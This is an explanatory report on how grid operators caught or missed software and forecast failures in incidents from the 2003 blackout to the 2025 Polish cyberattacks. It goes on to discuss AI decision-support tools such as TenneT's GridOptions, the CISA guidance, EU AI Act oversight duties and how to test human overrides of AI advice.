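FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The operators got no message about the failure, and the lack of new alarms seemed normal, so for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. Computer staff got an automatic page when a server failed at 14:41, and they restarted it, but they didn't check with the operators that alarms were working again.

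The regional reliability coordinator, MISO, might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was out of use for most of the afternoon. The estimator stopped giving good results at about 12:15 because its network model didn't include the loss of a line in another state. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on. After staff noticed, the estimator failed again because the model didn't include the loss of a different line. It was fully working by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

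Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main lines:

| Time | Event | Load on the line, as a share of its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line sags into a tree and trips | 44% |
| 15:32 | A second 345 kV line does the same | 88% |
| 15:41 | A third 345 kV line does the same | 93% |
| 15:46 | Operators begin to realise that the grid is in danger | |
| 16:06 | An overloaded fourth line trips and the cascade begins | |

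The first three lines to trip were all within their ratings, so even a working overload alarm wouldn't have warned of the trips. But a working alarm system would have alerted operators as soon as each breaker opened, so they would have known at 15:05, an hour before the cascade, that they had lost a major line.

The operators did get warnings by phone. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility American Electric Power called about a shared line that had briefly tripped and reclosed. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm for it. Later, staff at a nuclear plant phoned to report voltage spikes, and MISO called about a line. These callers had instruments that didn't depend on FirstEnergy's software. But each knew about only part of the problem, and the operators compared what they heard with displays that seemed normal. This looks like automation bias, although the operators had no particular reason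 to suspect their alarm system.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concludes that by about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. Operators did not try this, and the investigators thought it might already have been too late.

In hindsight, shedding load would have been worth trying. The blackout interrupted about 41 times as much demand as shedding would have, so even if both outages had lasted equally long, about a one in 41 chance of success would have justified it. The operators couldn't do that calculation because they didn't know that a collapse was coming or how far it would spread. The twenty minutes they had left might have been enough for a crew that already understood the situation, but they had only just begun to understand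 it.

### A warning that nobody trusted

In Wyoming, one control room's software did give a correct warning. At 12:43 on 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp opened a 500 kV line for planned work. Within six seconds, part of the grid in Wyoming and South Dakota separated from the rest and collapsed. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for more than nine hours. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, and NERC published the results of the official investigation in *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026).

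Wyoming generates about twelve times as much electricity as it uses, and two 500 kV lines carry much of the surplus away. An automatic scheme cuts wind generation if one of them is lost. Before the switching, PacifiCorp staff followed the company's manual and raised the scheme's trigger above the actual flow so that it wouldn't disconnect wind farms unnecessarily. They then relied on contingency analysis to check whether the grid could manage without both the line and the scheme, and the analysis showed no problem.

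The result was wrong for several reasons. The program had calculated a voltage of 450 kV at a key substation, which should have counted as a violation, but nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms for that equipment when it entered service in 2020. The true voltage would have been even lower, because 43% of the generators in the model had missing or ineffective limits on their reactive power, so the simulation let them supply as much as the grid needed. Wrong settings also kept the program from monitoring several possible failures in the area, including the loss of this line.

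RC West, the area's reliability coordinator, ran its own contingency analysis program. After PacifiCorp effectively switched off the automatic scheme, the program began to show that losing the line would cause dangerously low voltage. The operators doubted this because the program had failed to solve cases in the area about 64 times in the previous two months, and separate studies had found no real danger. Nobody had told them that the scheme was off, and they didn't know, since the only sign was a small white box on a display changing from solid to empty.

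RC West asked an engineer to check. The engineer managed to run a separate study, but wasn't satisfied with the results and kept investigating. At 12:20, RC West phoned PacifiCorp, and they mainly discussed a telecommunications failure in Utah. RC West came away expecting PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation before it opened the line. PacifiCorp thought the reduction was no longer necessary, because the other outage that had prompted it was over. They didn't speak again before PacifiCorp opened the breaker 23 minutes later.

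Voltage at the substation fell to 28% of normal in about a third of a second. WECC and NERC found that nobody could act manually during the collapse. But before the switching, RC West only had to tell PacifiCorp to wait. Delaying maintenance by a few hours would have done very little harm, so even a small chance that the warning was real justified the delay.

The 64 earlier results didn't show that this chance was negligible. If one warning in 100 were real, a run of 64 false ones would still happen more than half the time. The new warning also differed from most of the earlier ones, which came from cases the program couldn't solve. This time the program had at first solved the case and found a low voltage. An operator who has seen about one false warning a day for two months may easily miss that difference.

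A neighbouring coordinator, SPP, also saw no problem, because it had modelled the automatic scheme as working. Two of the three control rooms therefore had reassuring but wrong results. Comparing results would have helped only if someone had asked why they differed, which would probably have revealed that the scheme was off.

### Quick actions that made things worse

After the Wyoming collapse, some operators acted quickly without knowing how far the outage extended. PacifiCorp switched a 500 kV line back on after three minutes. With so few customers connected, the line pushed voltage up to 587 kV. At 13:00, PacifiCorp restored another line and unexpectedly energised the network of a neighbouring utility, Black Hills Energy, which had no generators running and very little load.

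Black Hills' operators didn't notice right away that their grid had power again. Their display showed a line as in service whenever its breakers were closed, whether or not it carried voltage. They also still had unaddressed alarms from the first collapse, which had just tripped equipment serving hundreds of thousands of customers. The area blacked out a second time at 14:18. At a power plant, a reconnected line fed power into a generator that had almost stopped turning and badly damaged it.

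RC West couldn't see the whole problem either. A data link to SPP had failed at 12:20 and stayed down for 64 minutes. After the collapse, its state estimator failed for 32 minutes, and contingency analysis didn't run. With this limited view, RC West decided it didn't need to start its restoration plan.

Restoration went much better after SPP set up a joint call at 14:16 and everyone eventually joined. The call let operators combine information that no single control room had. It also helped that RC West had redesigned its alarm system a few years earlier to show only the most critical alarms in a major disturbance. Its operators said this let them quickly identify which equipment was out of service.

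WECC and NERC note that most restoration training starts from a complete blackout, whereas these operators had to repair a grid that was partly intact. They recommend practising such cases and checking a second source to confirm whether a line is in service, such as its voltage in addition to its breaker position.

### Texas: minutes from a total blackout

In February 2021, forecasting and planning failed in Texas. During a severe cold spell, generation outages on ERCOT's grid averaged 34,000 MW for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT recorded that year. ERCOT's most pessimistic winter scenario had allowed for only about 14,000 MW of outages.

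Once the emergency began, operators could see it without a forecast, because plants kept failing and frequency kept falling in the early hours of 15 February. ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding at about 1:20 a.m. and increased the total in steps as more plants failed.

Frequency on the Texas grid fell to 59.302 hertz and, according to the full report by FERC and NERC, stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed below that level for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, it would have reached the nine-minute limit at which relays start to disconnect more power plants to protect them from damage. That could have blacked out the whole grid.

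Automatic load shedding gave limited protection. At the time, relays began disconnecting ordinary customers when frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, and it stopped falling 0.002 hertz above that. Between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, the timer on the power plants was running but those relays wouldn't act. Fast reserves had already responded, so further help had to come mostly from the operators.

This is probably the best evidence that a manual override can save a grid when the forecasts are wrong. The operators could respond to the low frequency without finding out why each plant had failed. It also helped that the decline lasted long enough for phone calls and that the right response was clear. In Spain in 2025, there wasn't enough time for phone calls, and the right response was unclear.

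The harm to people was still severe. ERCOT's orders reached 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). The federal figure of 23,418 MW is higher because it includes smaller cuts on neighbouring grids. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages to keep each one short. But they had to cut so much power that few other circuits were left to switch off in their place, apart from those serving hospitals and other critical users. Texas health officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

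Shedding load was very likely the right decision, because a collapse of the whole grid might have taken much longer to repair. But this override still left millions of people in freezing homes for days, and plants that worked in cold weather would have protected them far better.

### Winter Storm Elliott and a tool that stopped responding

Forecasts failed again in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the eastern United States. The consultancy ScottMadden reports that forecasts understated demand by about 10% at Duke Energy Carolinas and by 8,000 MW at PJM. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public power company, had prepared for the storm. But TVA said in its own review, quoted by the American Public Power Association, that the storm's speed and intensity exceeded both the forecasts and its preparations.

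Duke's forecasting model accurately predicted demand on Christmas Day and afterwards, once it had data from Christmas Eve, according to WUNC's *Equipment failure, among other reasons, to blame for Duke Energy's outages* (2023). Like other models that learn from past data, it could handle such cold after it had an example, but operators needed an accurate forecast a day earlier.

As in Texas, power plants failed and operators shed load by hand. TVA's cuts lasted nearly eight hours in total and reached 3,000 MW. Duke's two utilities in the Carolinas cut 1,900 MW at their peaks, for a combined three hours, according to Power Magazine. Cuts across the region totaled about 5,000 MW. They kept the shortage from becoming a wider collapse, but Duke had trouble reconnecting customers afterward.

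Duke had used an automated tool since 2017 to rotate outages. It chose which circuits to disconnect and for how long, and then restored them. INDY Week reports that outages began at 6:14 a.m. on 24 December and that the tool had disconnected 234 circuits by 6:45. It stopped responding at 7:10. At 7:35, the control centre also tripped two transmission lines, presumably to cut demand faster than staff could by disconnecting individual circuits.

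When Duke's tool failed, staff had to restore power by hand and take over some of the disconnecting. WFAE's *'We own what happened'* (2023) reports that they began reconnecting customers at 8 a.m. and finished by 4 p.m. About 500,000 customers had lost power. Duke had told them to expect outages of 15 to 30 minutes, but some waited for hours.

Operators easily noticed this failure and had a manual fallback, but the fallback was much slower. The two utilities needed to shed load for only three hours between them, so many customers probably stayed without power long after the shortage had ended.

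Duke had tested the tool on 12 December, less than two weeks earlier. In early January, the company still didn't know why the tool had failed. A routine test may not strain software as much as handling hundreds of circuits on the coldest morning of the year. It would therefore be sensible to test such a tool at full scale in a simulation, and to check how long restoration takes without it. How long people stay disconnected depends on how quickly the utility can reconnect them, though utilities tend to think of load shedding as a decision to disconnect people.

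### Ukraine: operators who could see but couldn't act

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for months.

The operators noticed the final stage immediately. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across the screen and open breakers. The operator tried to take back control, but the attackers had already changed the password, and they ended the session. They also damaged the software in devices that passed commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers from another computer. To slow the response further, the attackers flooded a call centre with fake calls.

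The companies couldn't use SCADA for an override because the attackers were using it. They sent crews to the substations to close breakers manually and restored power within about six hours. They had to keep running parts of their networks by hand for months while they repaired their control systems.

The manual fallback worked because it didn't rely on the computers that the attackers controlled. It also required breakers that people could operate on site and enough crews who knew how. A company with more remote substations or fewer field staff might have taken much longer to restore power. Six hours is far too slow to stop a cascade, so local switching can help a grid recover from a blackout but can rarely prevent one.

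### Poland: the right response to the wrong diagnosis

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during cold, snowy weather. They destroyed the software in controllers that connect the farms to grid operators, so operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the national cybersecurity team's official account, says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have stayed stable.

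The same attackers tried to erase data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the attack. This was a clear success for automated detection, but it came late. Signs of suspicious activity had appeared several months earlier, and in July the attackers had copied the plant's entire database of user accounts.

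A smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people was less well protected. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got in through a private mobile data network that the plant shared with a wind farm. One of the plant's controllers still had its default password. At about 7 a.m., the attackers stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and changed the passwords to lock staff out.

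The plant's staff assumed that contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. The staff started recovery work at about 7:30, resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The plant was soon running again, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The staff therefore fixed the problem without a correct diagnosis, much as symptom-based procedures are meant to allow. But misdiagnosing it was risky. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have struck again during more than two and a half hours of repairs. Resetting the controllers also erased the logs that might have shown what had happened. Accepting this may have been reasonable to restore heat quickly in winter, but the staff didn't know they were making that choice.

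The company reported the shutdown "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* (2026), investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran old software that kept its logs after a reset. The main attacks have since been formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service, but CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant.

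### The rescues that nobody investigates

Official investigations mostly cover blackouts, so the best-documented cases are those in which operators failed or customers lost power anyway. When an operator questions a strange reading, phones a substation and prevents a blackout, there may be no investigation. If the other Polish attacks had happened on a different day, the incident that led to the rescue at the smaller plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error.

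We can't calculate from these cases how often operators catch what software misses, because the investigation reports cover faults that caused blackouts, not those that operators caught in time. If ten hidden faults caused blackouts over twenty years, the reports would look the same whether operators had caught another ten or another thousand. The reports are much better evidence of how operators fail. They show, for example, that alarms can stop silently and that repeated false warnings can lead people to dismiss a real one.

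NERC's records of energy management system (EMS) failures partly correct for this, because they include failures that did no harm. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 failures in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. None of the 42 led to a loss of generation, lines or customers, and neither did any of the 220 that companies reported for 2018 to 2020. The 2003 blackout was therefore not typical of control room software failures.

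In most of these 262 failures, though, there was probably no serious disturbance for operators to miss, so they shouldn't be credited with 262 rescues. If each failure lasted about an hour, together they equal about eleven days of operation for a single control room, and most control rooms can go that long without a serious disturbance. The figures do suggest that a typical failure is not very dangerous. If each had carried a 1% chance of lost load, the chance of getting through all 262 without losing load would have been only about 7%.

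The records also leave out some of the most relevant cases, including failures that staff fixed quickly. They cover losses of at least 30 minutes that significantly affect operators' decisions, and some of the reporting is voluntary. NERC notes that many companies now have support staff on site around the clock, who often fix the state estimator or contingency analysis before a failure becomes reportable.

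The count also omits some dangerous failures, because a company can report a failure only if someone notices it. PacifiCorp's missing voltage alarms went unnoticed for five years, and its software ran normally throughout, so there was no outage to report. In several Canadian cases from 2019 and 2020, NERC found that badly configured alarms had delayed operators in noticing that their tools had failed. The count is therefore least complete for silent failures, the kind that contributed to the 2003 blackout.

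Energy emergencies provide some further evidence of successful responses. Companies in North America declared the highest level of emergency 21 times in 2024, and operators disconnected customers in only one of those cases, for about 26 minutes. The other 20 cannot all be counted as successful responses, because nine of the 21 declarations came from an area whose rules require one before it can ask its neighbours for help. Most of the emergencies were also shortages that operators could see coming, so they provide little evidence about hidden faults.

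NERC's figures for protection systems come closer to a real error rate. In 2024, NERC counted 1,085 misoperations, in which protection acted wrongly or failed to act, against 19,370 operations, or about 5.6%. No similar count seems to exist for operators. Control rooms could start one by recording each time someone doubted a reading or a software result, what they did, and whether they were right. RC West already knew that its software had failed to solve about 64 cases in two months. If control rooms also recorded which warnings proved correct, operators would have a better basis for deciding when to ignore a warning.

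## How are AI tools in control rooms supervised, and what do the rules require?

A record of which warnings proved correct would be just as useful for AI tools, but few control rooms have had an AI adviser long enough to compile one. As of late 2026, grid operators mostly use AI for forecasting and spotting unusual data, and less often for advice on what to switch.

### What AI does in control rooms

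ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools that the Texas grid operator already uses. One forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The other flags unusual market prices but doesn't monitor equipment. ERCOT thinks language models could one day guide staff through extreme weather, but it warns that they lack safety guardrails and aren't adapted to physical principles.

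NESO, which runs Britain's grid, looked at software that rearranges the network to relieve overloaded lines. It found that trials were promising, but the tools were still confined to test environments or gave control rooms only limited support. A handful of transmission operators had begun to use machine learning for this. NESO also found the calculations too slow for decisions within the day and the displays too basic for control rooms. Grid engineers still mostly work out solutions by hand and check them in a simulator, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators.

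More AI tools are coming. The US Department of Energy is funding AI to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), and PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its own work in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The funding and the summit are evidence of interest in these tools more than of their use.

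None of these accounts describes a learned system that switches transmission lines or disconnects customers without a person's approval. AI is more likely to act alone in small local controllers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners report in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their guidance for infrastructure companies, that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models. These models detect local anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. The guidance covers many industries, so it doesn't show how common such controllers are on power grids.

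A forecast can also affect the grid without anyone approving it. If it feeds software that sets power plants' output targets, an error in the forecast changes how much the plants generate, and an operator may see only the result. A company that wants to know where AI affects the grid should therefore trace which systems use each tool's output.

### GridOptions, step by step

The best-documented advisory tool is GridOptions, which the Dutch transmission operator TenneT uses to plan for overloaded lines. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. One of them works for TenneT and helped build GridOptions.

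The tool suggests changes inside substations, where lines meet at conductors called busbars. A switch called a coupler can join two busbars or separate them. Opening the coupler changes which lines are connected, so power takes a different route. This costs almost nothing compared with paying a power plant to change its output.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covers nine substations on part of the 110 kV grid, where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. It works on the evening before the day in question:

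1. It takes TenneT's network model and the forecasts of generation and demand for each period of the next day.
2. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with all equipment working and after each possible single failure. To save time, it uses a simplified calculation.
3. It discards arrangements that would overload a line, and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
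4. It joins the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day and looks for the best plans under many different priorities.
5. It groups similar plans and picks about 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
6. It recalculates these with the full simulator that TenneT's operators already use, and shows the results in a table.

The search is far too large to do by hand. If each substation had ten possible ways to separate its busbars, and at most three substations could be separated at once, there would be 87,691 arrangements, or about 2.1 million hourly cases a day, before counting any failures.

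Step 4 needs many priorities because a plan that lowers the flows may require a lot of switching. As a simplified example, take three plans:

| Plan | Highest line loading after a failure | Switching operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 2 |
| C | 84% | 8 |

If the tool counts one switching operation as equally bad as half a percentage point of loading, plan C scores best. Plan B scores best at three points per operation, and plan A at ten. No calculation can settle how much a switching operation should count, so the tool shows a range of plans and leaves the choice to the operator.

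This first version searches and calculates rather than learning from data. Its developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up later. Its mistakes are therefore likely to come from a wrong forecast, a wrong network model or something it leaves out. For example, it leaves out voltage, which is a goal for later versions, so a plan could relieve an overloaded line and still leave the operator with a voltage problem.

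### What the operator can reject

GridOptions can't switch anything, so operators can reject all of its plans simply by ignoring them. They can also inspect the predicted flows for any hour and any single failure, and see which switches a plan would change. Operators prefer the default plan, which keeps all the couplers closed, when it is safe.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against several options helps keep people from relying on a tool too much or dismissing it too quickly. That is plausible, since an operator who has to compare plans can't simply click "accept". But operators can't yet enter their own plan to compare with the tool's proposals. The tool also doesn't show how uncertain its results are, although Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider this information necessary for people to trust it appropriately.

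Twenty or thirty unfamiliar plans a day were too many for operators to supervise, because they have to understand each plan thoroughly before using it. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore replaced the daily search with a fixed shortlist, and the software tests only those plans each day. Developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. TenneT gave up some of the tool's capability so that people could check its advice, which is probably the most useful lesson from the project so far.

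Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. If that means 10–20% of the existing flow, a line at 110% of its limit would fall to between 88% and 99%. The figure comes from the tool's developers and doesn't measure how operators use the plans. There appear to be no published measurements of how often operators adopt the tool's proposals or whether they would notice a bad one.

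### An overload that the forecast missed

Koster's master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), comes closest to showing how TenneT's operators deal with a software error. Koster watched eight operators across two half-shifts in a control room where GridOptions was one of many tools.

During the visit, the loading on one connection rose to 110%. The operator opened the forecast, which showed no overload, and began to look for a cause. At 120%, alarms went off. The operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the overload enough. Paying plants to cut their output would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left that section unable to withstand another failure. The operator then arranged for two producers to reduce their output, and finally found that the overload was caused by a plant producing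 70 MW after declaring it would produce nothing.

GridOptions uses the same forecasts, so a plan it made the evening before presumably wouldn't have allowed for those 70 MW. The operator caught the error because live measurements contradicted the forecast. Here a person did catch what a model missed, but the error was easy to notice because the line's loading was on display and alarms soon confirmed it.

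Koster also found that operators routinely check forecasts against other sources, partly because they are responsible for the decision. This takes a lot of time and effort. The forecasts were updated only every one to three hours and didn't explain why a problem was expected. During an overload, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and more information got in the way. If an AI adviser needs careful checking, operators may therefore supervise it least during grid emergencies.

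### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

The agencies want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend designing the system so that a person has to step in at certain points. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant could trigger this intervention. On a grid, for instance, an AI controller might adjust voltage targets within a narrow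 band but need a person's approval to go outside it.

They also tell companies to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI and to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI if it failed. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds, which are much easier to set for some tools than for others. A company can compare a demand forecast with actual demand a few hours later, so it could, for example, return to a simpler forecast whenever the average error over six hours passed 5%. Setting a threshold for an anomaly detector is harder because a missed fault doesn't appear in its record until somebody finds the fault another way. It is harder still for an adviser because nobody sees what would have happened under a plan the operator rejected. To find out whether the performance of these tools has dropped,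 a company would have to insert known faults or replay past events.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. This still allows a language model to summarise alarms or find the right procedure, but the boundary between such tasks and safety decisions isn't sharp. If a summary leaves out the one alarm that matters, the model has largely determined the safety decision that the operator makes.

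The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills, and suggest training them to check its output against other instruments or their own senses. They want companies to know how often a tool raises false alarms compared with real ones, and to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

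### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For electricity, these are systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

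This leaves a lot of room for argument. An AI system that decided when to disconnect customers to stop a collapse would very likely count, but a demand forecast used to schedule power plants probably wouldn't. GridOptions is in between, because it helps prevent overloads but operators check its plans with their usual software. Its first version might even fall outside the Act's definition of AI, since it doesn't learn. Its developers are following the Act and regard a full risk assessment as the first step.

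Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do, with examples of what this could involve in a control room.

| Duty under Article 14 | Possible example in a control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | The display shows how old the forecast is and which lines have only one meter |
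| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes advice that is plausible but wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator can tell present loading from loading after a failure |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator's own study tools still work when the AI is off |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The last approved settings stay in force while conventional control takes over |

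The last duty is the hardest to meet on a grid because a grid has no single safe state. Freezing a voltage controller may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when voltage is already rising. Engineers have to decide in advance what will take over control when an operator presses the stop button.

Companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

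These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. The Act generally covers systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, so a tool that a control room installs in 2026 could stay outside the rules for years.

### NERC and New York

North America has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act for grid software. A NERC white paper discusses AI in real-time operations, but companies don't have to follow it. NERC's binding standards give operators the duty and authority to act, and require certified staff in real-time operating positions, whatever software is running. If an AI tool gives bad advice, the company still has to keep the grid within its limits.

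This approach doesn't depend on what counts as AI, which is an advantage, but a company can comply without testing whether its operators would notice a bad recommendation. A standard that makes someone responsible for the outcome gives the company a reason to test but doesn't describe the test.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The commission will compare those policies with common frameworks for AI governance. The risks it names include invented output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". After this first disclosure, utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now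 requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The uses known so far are mostly outside the control room. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. But the commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so the inventories could also include ordinary forecasting software. An inventory could show which tools feed into others, which a company needs to know before it can switch one off safely, but it won't make an override work.

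### Does a required overseer add safety?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that operators have information the software lacks. CISA and its partners say that people who remain involved provide context, catch errors and stay in practice. The case of the undeclared 70 MW in the Netherlands supports the points about context and errors. A legal duty may also give companies a reason to pay for things they would otherwise skip, such as a working bypass and time for training.

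Critics reply that requiring a person to be present doesn't ensure that they will notice a rare failure of reliable automation. The overseer may then mainly be someone to blame. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver, whereas here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where operators made serious mistakes but an indicator light had misled them.

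In a 2025 paper, the lawyers Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism of the EU rules, that the AI Act doesn't adequately address how a tool's design and working conditions cause automation bias. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not reduce it much. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into automation bias, and both the provider and the company using the tool to be accountable.

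Human oversight depends on conditions such as workload. Suppose an operator has to approve 200 AI recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. Even with no other work, the operator could check only 72 of them, or 36%. If the operator chose these at random and caught every error in them, on average 64% of the bad recommendations would still go through, each with a signed approval.

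An operator's approval also means little if there is no time left to choose an alternative. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Suppose an overload must be cleared within 15 minutes and the operator's alternative to the AI's plan takes ten, so the last time to decide is minute five. If the AI's advice arrives at minute three and takes four minutes to check, the operator finishes checking at minute seven. By then it is too late to start the alternative, and load shedding may be the only option left.

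Both sides seem to be right about different control rooms. An overseer adds safety when they have a separate source of information, enough time, the authority to refuse and another way of doing the job. Without these, requiring human approval mostly moves responsibility to the operator. It may even reduce safety if engineers leave out an automatic safeguard because they expect a person to catch the problem. The AI Act covers authority and training fairly directly but is vaguer about time and independent information, which have mattered at least as much in real emergencies.

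### What a meaningful override test would include

A company could find out which kind of overseer it has by testing the tool and its operators together before relying on them. A demonstration that the "off" switch works isn't enough. A useful test would borrow from the missing experiment on hidden faults, with crews doing their normal work in a simulator, some sessions in which the tool's advice is sound, and replays in which nobody acts. For an AI tool, it should add at least the following:

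- **Bad advice without warning.** In some sessions the tool should make a plausible but harmful recommendation. In others it should stay silent about a real fault, or keep showing results based on old data.
- **A complete alternative.** After rejecting the advice, the crew has to bring the grid back within limits by other means. The clock should start when the problem begins, not when the operator rejects the advice.
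- **A long spell without the tool.** Staff should run at least one busy shift with it switched off, including any forecasts or displays that depend on it.

The company should repeat the test after any significant update, because a new version may fail in ways that operators haven't learned to recognise.

The company should count unnecessary rejections because they can easily outnumber the useful ones. Suppose 1% of a tool's recommendations are bad, and operators reject half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop 5 bad ones and about 50 good ones. These rejections are worthwhile overall if a bad recommendation does more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. That would often be true on a grid, but the company should work it out for each tool.

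A short test can't show that a crew reliably catches bad recommendations. If a crew catches ten out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, crews would have to catch 59 in a row. Few companies could run that many trials for every tool, so they might pool results from several control rooms that use the same one. They could also rely less on the operator's vigilance by limiting what the tool can do and giving the operator an instrument that doesn't share the tool's data.
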